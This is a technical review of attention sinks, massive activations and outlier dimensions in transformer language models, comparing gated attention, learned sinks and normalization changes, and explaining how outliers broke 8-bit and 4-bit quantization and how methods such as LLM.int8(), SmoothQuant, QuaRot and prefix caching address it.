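Each head can now attend to a position that isn't in the text. This model predicted text as well as standard GPT-2 but had no massive activations. Its largest values instead grew gradually with depth. A third GPT-2, which used Xiao and colleagues' learned sink token, performed equally well but still developed massive activations.

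In one modified model, a learned token enters at the bottom of the network like any other token, so each layer must still build a recognizable key from the token's residual stream, and massive activations are one way to do this. In the other, the parameters $k'$ and $v'$ give every head a key and value directly. The experiment can't show which of $k'$ and $v'$ matters because it added both.

Vision transformers provide further evidence that the content of a sink can be constant. Some versions of the image model DINOv2 have *registers*, extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. In the largest version, massive activations occur only in one register. Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced every register's values at every layer with averages over 10,000 images, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four model sizes. The amount of attention from other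 tokens to the registers could still vary, so the result is consistent with an implicit gate as well as an implicit bias.

Learned sinks without a value vector separate the two explanations better. OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned term to each head's softmax denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than 1, and the missing weight contributes nothing to the output. This corresponds to setting $v_0$ to zero in the first equation. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found no attention sinks on real tokens and no massive activations in gpt-oss (*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*). This suggests that a head mainly needs a way to reduce its output, and can do without the constant that a sink also adds.

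The zero sink is the same formula with $b$ fixed at 0. For that sink to take 99% of the weight from 1,000 tokens with equal scores, each score must be about −11.5. A learned $b$ can be larger, so the sink can take the same share without the scores being as low. Fixing $b$ at 0 rules this out, which may be why the 160-million-parameter model with a zero sink still benefited from keeping several initial tokens.

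### Adding a gate

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested the gate more thoroughly. They compared over 30 variants of attention in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters and dense models with 1.7 billion. Their gate is

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta),$$

where $Y$ is the output of the attention heads, $X$ is the normalized input to the attention block, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A gate input of −5 multiplies the output by 0.007, so a head can nearly switch itself off without attending to a sink.

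The table compares mixture-of-experts models after 400 billion training tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

| Change | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201M | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| gate on each channel of the head outputs | 201M | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| one gate for each head's output | 1.6M | 5.792 | 60.05 |
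| gate on the values | 25M | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| gate on the queries | 201M | 5.981 | 58.74 |
| gate on the keys | 25M | 6.016 | 59.18 |
| gate after combining the heads | 100M | 6.017 | 59.41 |

Extra parameters don't explain the improvement, since one gate per head adds very few and works almost as well as the best variant. The position of the gate matters more. Gating queries or keys doesn't help much, and neither does gating after the heads are combined. The first changes where a head attends, but the head's weights must still sum to 1, and the second can't turn down individual heads.

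In a comparison of a standard and a gated model, the gate reduced the average share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated models also scored over 10 points higher on RULER, a long-context benchmark. The gate added less than 2% to the running time.

Gating also made training more stable. At a learning rate of 0.008, a standard 48-layer model reached a perplexity of 9.195, while the gated version reached 7.325 (lower is better). In a longer run at the same rate, the standard model failed to train and the gated one reached 7.078.

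Not all of this improvement can be credited to the removal of sinks. Without a gate, a head's value and output matrices combine into a single low-rank linear map, and a gate between them makes the map nonlinear. Qiu and colleagues consider this nonlinearity one of two main reasons for the improvement. The other is that most gate values are close to zero, which gives each token a sparse selection of head outputs. The gain was also smaller in 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130.

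### Separating spikes from sinks

Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared many of these changes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from the earlier training experiments, changing one part of its design at a time. Their sink ratio also counts heads whose sink is a later token in the first half of the sequence.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
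| sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| sandwich normalization, with only queries and keys normalized on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| one gate per token, shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| constant gate per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| gate based only on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
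| gate based only on the token embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

*Sandwich normalization* normalizes each block's output as well as its input, so a single block can no longer add an enormous value. *DynamicTanh* replaces RMSNorm with $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$, applied to each value separately. A large value in one dimension then doesn't affect the others and can't make a token's normalized row nearly constant. Both changes greatly reduce the spikes but leave the sinks in place, and neither makes perplexity worse.

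Massive activations are therefore one way to build an attention sink, but they aren't required. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the DynamicTanh model still used its first token as a stable reference point, but they don't explain how the model's attention heads recognize that token.

This is evidence against Shi and colleagues' stronger claim that sinks result from massive activations and the near-constant representations they create, not from the softmax. Their own intervention made sinks less dominant but didn't eliminate them. Earlier work cited in Qiu and colleagues' 2026 paper also found that sinks disappear when the softmax is replaced with a sigmoid, which doesn't force the attention weights to sum to 1. Shi and colleagues may still be right about how sinks usually arise in trained pre-norm models.

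Only gates that depend on the current representation, and are computed separately for each head or channel, nearly eliminate sinks, which supports the implicit-gate explanation. A constant gate multiplies a head's output by the same number for every token, which the output matrix could already do. The learned $b$ in gpt-oss is also constant, but the share of attention it absorbs depends on the other scores, which change with the text.

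The constant gates also serve as a control. They halve the largest value even though they add nothing the model couldn't already compute, so differences of about a factor of two in this column may reflect how training unfolded rather than what a component does. The falls from 3,818 to 202 or 153 are much too large to explain this way. Both remaining values are above 100, but without the median magnitudes it is unclear whether they still count as massive activations.

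Gates reduce both spikes and sinks in these runs, but *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* concludes that gates, learned key-value biases and normalization can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. The 7-billion-parameter results agree with this for normalization, but for gates they agree only when all heads share one gate per token. The type of gate may explain the conflict, but the measured drop to 4.5% makes the general claim about gates doubtful.

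Gating may also remove most of the compression that massive activations cause, without worsening perplexity. In the 100-token example, replacing the massive activations with a single value of 202 would lower the first row's share of the squared length from 98.8% to about 29%. This assumes the gated model is similar to the example, since Shangwen Sun and colleagues didn't measure compression in these models.

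### Head size and the feed-forward block

A sink needs a key that queries can reliably distinguish from ordinary keys. Heads with more dimensions have more room to separate these keys, so they should form sinks more easily. This matches the 7-billion-parameter runs, where increasing head size from 8 to 128 dimensions raises the sink ratio from 4.1% to 46.0% and the largest value from 291 to 3,818.

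Smaller heads also give the model less total attention capacity, and perplexity was 11.3 with the smallest heads. So Shangwen Sun and colleagues ran a second series that kept the number of heads times their size at 4,096. The sink ratio still rose with head size, from 11.0% with 512 heads of size 8 to 52.1% with 16 heads of size 256. Perplexity fell from 10.7 to 10.1, so better training could account for some of the increase, but the effect of head size doesn't depend on adding capacity.

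By contrast, the gated feed-forward block that normally creates massive activations could be replaced. With an ordinary two-layer block, like the one in GPT-2, the largest value was 3,369 and the sink ratio was 69.3%. Even a model with extra attention layers in place of all feed-forward blocks had a largest value of 637 and a sink ratio of 73.9%. According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, both kinds of feed-forward block concentrate the growth of large values in a single step, while the attention-only model has to build them up over several layers.

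### Training only on long contexts

Normalization can remove spikes while keeping sinks. Changing which positions count toward the training loss has nearly the opposite effect. A model normally learns to predict every token in a sequence, including those with only a few tokens before them, but Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained some models only on predictions made late in the sequence.

| Positions included in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
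|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

When the loss excludes early positions, the sink ratio falls to between 1.2% and 13.0%, while the largest value grows roughly twofold to elevenfold. Enormous spikes therefore don't guarantee widespread sinks, and the normalization results show that widespread sinks don't require enormous spikes.

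Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text. They found that, in a normal model, heads with sinks attend mostly to tokens close to the query, apart from the sink itself. Such a head can use the sink to ignore distant tokens when those tokens aren't helpful. Sun and colleagues argue that this is less necessary in a model trained only on long contexts.

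The measurement may exaggerate the effect. The paper reports using 64-token sequences for every sink ratio, but the last four models in the table never received a training loss for predictions at those positions. Training therefore put little pressure on their heads to learn sensible attention patterns for such early queries, and the heads might still use sinks at position 3,000. Measuring the sink ratio only for queries beyond position 2,048 would show whether sinks have disappeared altogether or only at positions where the models had no direct training.

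Extending the context range from 256 to 4,096 positions leaves the sink ratio nearly unchanged. This also doesn't fit easily with the idea that sinks protect against mixing. If they did, one might expect more sinks in longer contexts, which contain more tokens to mix.

### Outlier dimensions as a volume control

The experiments above mainly concern massive activations. In a 2026 paper, Qiu and colleagues extend the argument to outlier dimensions, which they call "residual sinks". They propose that both kinds of outlier rescale the other values through normalization. In a 2026 talk, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu presents this rescaling as essential to stable training.

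Suppose a row has one outlier of size $M$, and the rest of the row has length $r$. After RMSNorm, the rest has length

$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{r}{\sqrt{M^2+r^2}}.$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 32$, this is 64 without an outlier and 19.5 when $M = 100$. The outlier shrinks the other values, much as an attention sink shrinks a head's output. Even an outlier of constant size has an effect that a fixed gain can't reproduce. When $M$ is much larger than $r$, the result is nearly proportional to $r$, so the next block can detect differences in row length that RMSNorm would otherwise remove.

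The learned gains suggest that the outlier itself isn't the useful signal. In one model, dimension 304 is large at nearly every token, but the gain applied to it right after normalization falls as low as 0.004, while most gains are close to 1. The dimension affects the size of the other values during normalization, and the gain then shrinks it to almost nothing. Sink tokens are similar because they receive a lot of attention but have small value vectors.

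To test the idea, Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. In some runs, they capped values in the residual stream. In others, they added *PreAffine*, a learned multiplier for each dimension before RMSNorm, or *GatedNorm*, a small gate after RMSNorm. A difference of 0.01 in loss corresponds to about 1% in perplexity.

| Change | Largest value | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
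| none | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| values capped at 100 or at 10 | – | training failed |
| attention gate | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| attention gate, values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| attention gate, values capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| attention gate and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| attention gate and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| DynamicTanh and attention gate | 32 | 2.041 |
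| DynamicTanh, attention gate and a gate after each DynamicTanh | 53 | 1.969 |

The capped runs give the clearest evidence. Without an attention gate, training fails under a cap of 100, but with the gate the model trains even under a cap of 10 and performs only 0.003 worse. The gate evidently provides most of what the model got from the large values.

That result also limits how much one can attribute to outlier dimensions. The gated model has weak sinks and few massive activations, so the cap mainly affects outlier dimensions, and removing every value above 10 raises perplexity by about 0.3%. GatedNorm lowers the loss by only 0.006. Each setting has one reported run, so differences this small could be partly due to chance.

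The benefit looks larger in a mixture-of-experts model with 24 billion parameters, where GatedNorm raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 52.71 to 54.79. One mathematics benchmark rose by 8.8 points, which accounts for 0.8 of the 2.1-point gain. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why models need this rescaling.

Models trained with OrthoAdam work well without outlier dimensions, which is still consistent with the rescaling explanation. RMSNorm's scaling depends on the norm of the whole row, so a large component spread over thousands of coordinates can shrink the other components as much as a single outlier can.

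### Models that use softmax in only some layers

Hybrid models provide another test. Most of their layers use linear attention, which has no softmax and so doesn't require weights to sum to 1, while the rest use softmax attention. If massive activations serve softmax attention, they should appear mainly where the model uses it.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* reports that in models with one full attention layer in every 12, the sink token's largest value peaked immediately before the full attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases. In one model that the researchers traced closely, layer 11 wrote a large value and the token became a sink in layer 12, which then cancelled most of the value.

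The researchers also trained 340-million-parameter models with a single full attention layer placed early, in the middle or late. The spike moved with the layer, which is strong evidence that it depends on where the softmax is and not on a particular depth. When full attention layers are closer together, the values between them stay large, until the pattern resembles the long plateau of an ordinary transformer. The same organization appears in 12 released models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters.

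Adding output gates to the full attention layers made the spikes much smaller, but a weak peak remained and became more visible during training. Removing the linear layers' own gates increased the spikes only moderately. This fits the idea that the gate substitutes for something specific to softmax attention, though not completely.

Maintaining the spikes between full attention layers improved some results. In six already trained models, the researchers held the affected values at the first token near their peak size throughout the layers in between. Average accuracy on four retrieval tasks rose from 35.3% to 37.1%, with most of the gain on two of them. They didn't have to retrain the models, but they first had to run each one normally to get the values. The result is puzzling if spikes are only a byproduct, although it only shows how existing models use them and doesn't show what a model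 trained without them would lack.

### Gates and learned sinks in released models

Developers have started building these substitutes into large models. The Qwen team at Alibaba, several of whose members co-wrote both Qiu papers, uses gated attention in Qwen3-Next. Their 2026 paper compares Qwen3-Next with three other open models.

| Model | Substitute | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
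|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | none | strong | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | none | strong | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-Next | gate | weaker | none prominent | yes |
| gpt-oss | learned sink | none on real tokens | none | yes |

Outlier dimensions remain in all four models, so a substitute that handles attention doesn't remove them. This supports treating them as separate from massive activations, but both can occur in the same dimension. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, dimension 1423 has a massive activation at the first token and is also large at most other tokens.

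The largest value the paper gives for Qwen3-Next is only 38.5. But its plots average over layers, and in a hybrid model like Qwen3-Next, spikes can be confined to a few layers. If 38.5 is also an average, the peak could be several times higher. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* still finds peaks before full attention in the later Qwen3.5 models, which follow every three linear attention layers with one gated full attention layer.

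*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial attention even though the model has a learned sink parameter. Adding such a parameter therefore doesn't necessarily fully replace the first token as a sink.

### Whether removal has a cost

Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that either the spikes or the sinks can be removed without measurable harm, and that their overlap is an incidental result of the usual architecture. Qiu and colleagues conclude in 2026 that outlier-driven rescaling is essential. Much of this disagreement comes from what each experiment left in place. Sandwich normalization removes most of the spikes but keeps the sinks, so attention heads can still reduce their own output. Per-head gates remove both but provide an explicit way to reduce that output. Neither result shows that a model can work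 without some way to do this.

The two groups do disagree directly about DynamicTanh. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, it gave a perplexity of 10.0, compared with 10.1 for RMSNorm. In the 2-billion-parameter runs, it raised the loss by 0.252, or about 29% in perplexity. (The paper gives the difference as 0.259, which matches a comparison with the gated model instead of the baseline it names.)

The learning rate is a likely reason. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, but the DynamicTanh version worked only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. They don't report the standard model at that rate, so part of the gap may come from slower learning rather than the loss of rescaling. Shangwen Sun and colleagues' baseline used a peak rate of 0.0003. Outliers might matter little at such a low rate but still make faster training possible. That would also fit with gates making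 training more stable at high rates. Testing both designs over the same range of learning rates would separate these effects.

The evidence on massive activations favors Shangwen Sun and colleagues, because models with far smaller activations predict text equally well, even without an attention gate. The evidence for their claim about sinks is weaker. The only ungated runs with good perplexity and few measured sinks were trained on long contexts, where the sink ratio may not count sinks at later positions. In every other case, a model that loses its sinks without losing accuracy has another way to reduce a head's output.

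## Why quantization broke on large models and how it was repaired

Engineers first encountered outlier dimensions as a rounding problem. A model with 175 billion parameters needs about 350 GB of memory when its weights are stored as 16-bit numbers. Storing them as 8-bit integers (int8) would halve that, and converting the activations to int8 as well can make multiplication faster. But rounding causes large errors when one value in a group is far larger than the others.

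### One large value in a row of ten

The usual method divides the largest magnitude in a group by 127 to get a step size $\Delta$, and then rounds every value to the nearest multiple of it:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max_j |x_j|}{127}, \qquad \hat{x}_j = \Delta\,\mathrm{round}(x_j/\Delta).$$

In his blog post, Dettmers works through a row of ten numbers with one outlier, −67. The table lists them from top to bottom and shows the values recovered after rounding.

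| Original value | Rounded without the −67 | Rounded with the −67 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| −0.23 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
| −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| −0.29 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| −2.11 | −2.11 | −2.11 |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| −67 | – | −67 |

The outlier raises the largest magnitude from 2.11 to 67, which increases the step from 0.017 to 67/127, or 0.53. Values with magnitudes below about 0.26 round to zero, and five different values round to 0.53 or −0.53. Apart from the outlier, only −0.53 and −2.11 stay close to their original values, because their magnitudes happen to be almost exactly one step and four steps.

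The mean error of the full row is 0.12. Dettmers compares this with his average of 0.015 for vectors without outliers. Without the −67, this row's error falls to about 0.003, so that single value makes the rounding error about 40 times larger.

### Why a scale for each token doesn't isolate the outlier

Giving each token its own scale keeps a large value in one row from affecting the others. This limits the effect of a massive activation to the one or two tokens where it occurs. It does little about an outlier dimension, which puts a value like −67 into nearly every row and so gives those rows a quantization step of about 0.5.

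A separate scale for each dimension would solve the problem, because the outlier column would then have a coarse step of its own. The obstacle is the matrix multiplication that follows. With one scale $\Delta_i$ for token $i$ and one scale $\delta_j$ for column $j$ of the weights, each entry of the product is

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik}W_{kj} \approx \Delta_i\,\delta_j \sum_k \bar{X}_{ik}\bar{W}_{kj},$$

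where the bars mark whole numbers. Both scales are the same for every term, so the hardware can add up the whole numbers first and rescale the total once. A scale for dimension $k$ would change from term to term and would have to stay inside the sum, which interrupts the fast integer arithmetic.

*SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) simulated all three choices of scale on OPT-66B. The model's average accuracy on four tasks was 69.5% in 16 bits. It fell to 33.1% with one scale for the whole table and 32.9% with one per token, but was 69.4% with one per dimension. Nearly all of the accuracy loss in this model therefore comes from differences between dimensions.

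### The 2022 results and the first repair

Dettmers and colleagues measured the perplexity of the five Fairseq models after several kinds of 8-bit quantization.

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Plain int8, one scale per table | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| One scale per token, one for all weights | 30.93 | 17.08 | 15.24 | 14.13 | 16.49 |
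| One scale per token and per weight column | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| The same, with a shifted range | 25.72 | 15.94 | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

In full precision, the 13-billion-parameter model predicts text better than the model half its size. With plain int8 it does worse, with a perplexity of 19.08 against 14.59 for the smaller model. Finer-grained scaling factors reduce the damage, but the larger model still does worse.

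In the table, quantization clearly fails only at 13 billion parameters, a somewhat larger size than in the usual account. With one scale per token and one per weight column, it raises perplexity by 5.7% at 1.3 billion parameters, 6.2% at 6.7 billion and 32% at 13 billion. Outlier dimensions reached every layer in both of the largest models, but they were larger in the 13-billion one, and Dettmers and colleagues give their growing magnitudes as the main reason quantization fails.

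The method in the row labelled "shifted range" relies on the large values in an outlier dimension nearly all having the same sign. Dettmers's ten numbers run from −67 to 0.34, so a scale that is symmetric around zero reserves half of its whole numbers for positive values that never occur. Shifting the range to fit the data, which Dettmers and colleagues call zeropoint quantization, halves the step to about 0.27. That is nearly enough at 6.7 billion parameters, but at 13 billion quantization still raises perplexity by 8%.

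Their own method, LLM.int8(), takes the outlier dimensions out of the 8-bit calculation altogether. If a dimension of the input contains at least one value of magnitude 6 or more, it goes into a set $O$, and the product splits into two parts:

$$Y_{ij} \approx \sum_{k \in O} X_{ik}W_{kj} + \Delta_i\,\delta_j\sum_{k \notin O}\bar{X}_{ik}\bar{W}_{kj}.$$

The first sum uses 16-bit numbers and the second uses 8-bit. In the row of ten, the last dimension moves to the first sum, and the step for the other nine returns to 0.017. Since the set contains at most seven dimensions in models of up to 13 billion parameters, more than 99.9% of the values stay in 8 bits. Perplexity then matches full precision at every size in the table, except for a small loss at 125 million parameters.

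A single large value is enough to put a dimension into $O$, so $O$ can also include a column with only one massive activation. The method protects the model from both kinds of outlier without distinguishing between them.

LLM.int8() saves memory more reliably than time. It makes BLOOM-176B 1.96 times smaller, and Dettmers and colleagues report that matrix multiplications of the size found in a 175-billion-parameter model run about twice as fast. Smaller models can slow down. Xiao and colleagues timed OPT-13B on batches of four 256-token texts and measured 237 milliseconds with LLM.int8() against 153 in 16 bits. For OPT-30B with 512 tokens, the two times were about equal.

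### Small models can fail too

Dettmers and colleagues conclude that using a separate scale for each token and weight column preserves performance up to 2.7 billion parameters. But their smallest model's perplexity rises from 25.65 to 35.84 with these scales, and more than triples with plain int8.

Large values seem to be part of the reason, since LLM.int8() brings the 125-million-parameter model's perplexity back to 25.83. But coarse rounding of the weights must also have contributed, because this model needed both 16-bit outlier dimensions and finer weight scaling. When Dettmers and colleagues moved the outlier dimensions to 16 bits but kept a single scale for all the weights, perplexity stayed at 30.76, almost the same as without the move.

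Small models can fail much more severely at 4 bits. Kaul and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits with a basic method and left the activations unrounded.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity in 16 bits | Perplexity with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 137M | 37.8 | 4,456 |
| GPT2-Medium | 350M | 28.8 | 2,435 |
| GPT2-Large | 812M | 25.2 | 571 |
| GPT2-XL | 1.6B | 23.2 | 7,982 |
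| Llama2-7B | 6.7B | 7.7 | 191,478 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8B | 10.2 | 2,087,638 |

Outliers can make quantization damage a model even when only the weights are rounded and the activations keep full precision. If rounding changes a weight by 0.01 and the weight then multiplies an activation of −67, the output changes by 0.67. Kaul and colleagues found that, in models they trained, the largest weights were those that multiply outlier dimensions. Large weights widen the quantization scale, so the other weights that share it are rounded more coarsely. Within the GPT-2 family, the damage doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size, and the second-largest model is damaged least.

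These numbers conflict with Xiao and colleagues' remark that, according to previous work, even 4-bit weights don't degrade the accuracy of large language models. The rounding procedure must explain part of the difference. *SpinQuant* (2024) reports a perplexity of 5.0 for a 70-billion-parameter model after simple rounding to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, compared with 3.5 for its own best method. That loss is real but far smaller than the one behind Llama2-7B's 191,478. So the collapse in the table depends on the particular basic method used as well as on the models, and it doesn't show that 4-bit weights are unusable.

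Kaul and colleagues also quantized models they had trained with Adam and ordinary attention. In the next table, "separate scales" means one scale per channel for inputs and weights, and "single scales" means one scale per tensor for inputs, weights and outputs.

| Model | Unquantized | 8 bits, separate scales | 8 bits, single scales | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M | 31.9 | 32.2 | 43.5 | 68.5 |
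| GPT-2, 130M | 22.9 | 23.1 | 46.5 | 679.9 |
| GPT-2, 350M | 16.4 | 16.5 | 52.5 | 118,507 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | 13.4 | 13.7 | 45.1 | 3,578 |
| Llama 2 design, 130M | 17.4 | 17.7 | 43.6 | 21.5 |

Using single scales multiplies perplexity by 1.4 in the smallest GPT-2 model and by 3.4 in the largest. The loss grows with size, but it is already severe at a fiftieth of 6.7 billion parameters. Separate scales raise perplexity by less than 2% in every model, which suggests that the trouble with the 125-million-parameter Fairseq model isn't typical of its size. With 4-bit weights, the loss again doesn't consistently follow model size. The 350-million-parameter model does worst and also trained for the most steps (960,000, compared with 600,000 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model), so training length may matter more here than size. Architecture also matters, since the Llama 2 design degrades far less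 than GPT-2 at 130 million parameters.

The usual explanation, that outlier dimensions make quantization fail as models grow, fits 8-bit quantization with one scale per token. In the Fairseq family, this method gets much worse between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, the same range over which outlier dimensions spread and grow. But the pattern doesn't hold for large models in general. Plain int8 cut OPT-175B's accuracy from 71.6% to 32.3%, but BLOOM-176B's only from 68.2% to 64.2%, and Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model lost nothing with per-token scales. Using a single scale for a whole table, or basic 4-bit rounding of the weights, can ruin even a model with little more than 100 million parameters.

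### Moving the scale into the weights

SmoothQuant, the method that Xiao and colleagues designed, keeps all the large matrix multiplications in 8 bits. Because an outlier dimension is large at nearly every token, a fixed factor can shrink it. The method divides each input dimension $k$ by a number $s_k$ and multiplies the matching row of weights by the same number:

$$Y = \big(X\,\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}\big)\big(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W\big), \qquad s_k = \frac{\max|X_k|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_k|^{1-\alpha}}.$$

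The product stays the same. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much of the difficulty moves from the activations to the weights. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the largest activation and the largest weight for dimension $k$ both become $\sqrt{\max|X_k|\max|W_k|}$.

Suppose activations reach 64 in an outlier dimension and 1 in an ordinary one, while the weights for both reach 0.25. After smoothing, both activations and weights reach 4 in the outlier dimension and 0.5 in the ordinary one. This reduces the gap in the activations from 64-to-1 to 8-to-1, but creates an 8-to-1 gap in the weights. Ordinary activations can now use about 16 steps on either side of zero instead of two.

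Xiao and colleagues estimate the factors from 512 sentences and fold them into the preceding layer, so they add no computation when the model runs. Moving too much or too little is harmful, and on OPT-175B only values of $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked well. GLM-130B needed 0.75, and the Llama-2 models needed 0.85 or 0.9.

SmoothQuant's fastest version, which uses one fixed scale per tensor, kept OPT-175B at 71.1% accuracy. BLOOM-176B lost 0.8 points and GLM-130B lost one point. OPT-13B took 112 milliseconds on a task that takes 153 milliseconds in 16 bits.

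The method breaks down at 4 bits, where the whole numbers run only from −7 to 7. An 8-to-1 gap between the largest and ordinary values leaves the ordinary ones smaller than one step. The method also suits outlier dimensions better than massive activations. If only the first token is large in some dimension, its value still determines $s_k$, and the division shrinks that dimension at every other token too. This seems to matter little with 8 bits and a scale per token, since the perplexity of Llama-2-7B, which has pronounced massive activations, rose only from 5.47 to 5.52.

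### Spreading the outliers by rotation

Rotating the residual stream changes its values but not the model's predictions, as long as the weights are rotated to match. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies such a rotation to already trained models, using a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$.

A vector with 67 in one coordinate and zeros in the other 4,095 turns into one whose coordinates all have magnitude

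$$\frac{67}{\sqrt{4{,}096}} = \frac{67}{64} \approx 1.05.$$

The vector's length is still 67, but no coordinate stands out. Now suppose the other 4,095 values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of being zero. After rotation, nearly all values lie between about −3 and 3, so the 8-bit step falls from 0.53 to about 0.024. Without rotation, the 4-bit step would be 9.6, which would round everything except the outlier to zero. Rotation reduces it to about 0.43.

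Rotation works for massive activations in the same way. After RMSNorm a row has length 64, so spreading it evenly over 4,096 coordinates gives values of magnitude about 1.

Rotating the residual stream adds no computation at run time, because Ashkboos and colleagues multiply the rotation into the weights beforehand. They first merge the RMSNorm gains into the next weight matrix, since the rotation doesn't commute with separate gains. This isn't possible inside a feed-forward block, where the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so the model applies a Hadamard rotation at run time, just before the last matrix. Similar steps cover the attention heads and the stored keys. For a vector of length $d$, a fast algorithm performs the Hadamard rotation in on the order of $d\log_2 d$ operations instead of $d^2$.

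The table gives perplexity on WikiText for LLaMA-2 models with 4-bit weights and activations. OmniQuant learns its scaling factors, and QUIK keeps 256 outlier dimensions in higher precision.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 |
| SmoothQuant | 83.12 | 35.88 | – |
| OmniQuant | 14.26 | 12.30 | – |
| QUIK | 8.87 | 7.78 | 6.91 |
| QuaRot | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |
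| QuaRot, one scale per 128 values | 5.93 | 5.26 | 3.61 |

QuaRot also stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in 4 bits, and still beats a method that handles outlier dimensions separately. In 8 bits, even simple rounding gives the rotated 7-billion-parameter model a perplexity of 5.50, almost the same as the original model's.

With rotation, larger models lose less accuracy from quantization than smaller ones, the opposite of the 2022 pattern. Average accuracy on six tasks fell by 4.2 points at 7 billion parameters, 2.8 at 13 billion and 1.1 at 70 billion. Perplexity rose by 11 to 14% in all three models, with no such trend by size.

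*SpinQuant* learns the rotation because a random one may not be the best. With 4-bit weights and activations, a 70-billion-parameter model has a perplexity of around 2 million after GPTQ, a widely used method that chooses rounded weights to limit the error. A learned rotation lowers this to 7.3, and adding Hadamard rotations lowers it to 3.8. The added rotations probably help by acting on large values inside the blocks, which a rotation of the residual stream alone doesn't affect.

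### Putting the sink tokens in a prefix

Prefix methods target only massive activations and rely on their tendency to appear at the first suitable tokens, as they do in Mistral-7B when a BOS token comes first. If every text starts with a few tokens chosen to trigger massive activations, later tokens should have few or none. The model can compute the keys and values of these prefix tokens once, store them, and reuse them for every text.

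A prefix helps most when the scales are fixed. If a sink token reaches 55 after normalization and all other tokens stay below 5, a single scale for the whole table needs a step of 0.43 with the sink included and 0.04 without it. A prefix can't remove outlier dimensions, because they occur at every token.

*Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024) looks for the prefix $p$ that minimizes the expected rounding error of the tokens that follow. Its method, CushionCache, builds a starting prefix by greedy search and then tunes it by training. *PrefixQuant* (2024) uses a simpler method, taking the tokens on which outliers most often occur as the prefix. In its own comparison, its perplexity is 1.20 lower than CushionCache's on Llama-3-8B and 2.62 lower than that of another prefix method on Llama-2-70B. The same comparison shows that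 both other methods lose a good deal of performance even at 8 bits, so a prefix alone is evidently not a complete repair.

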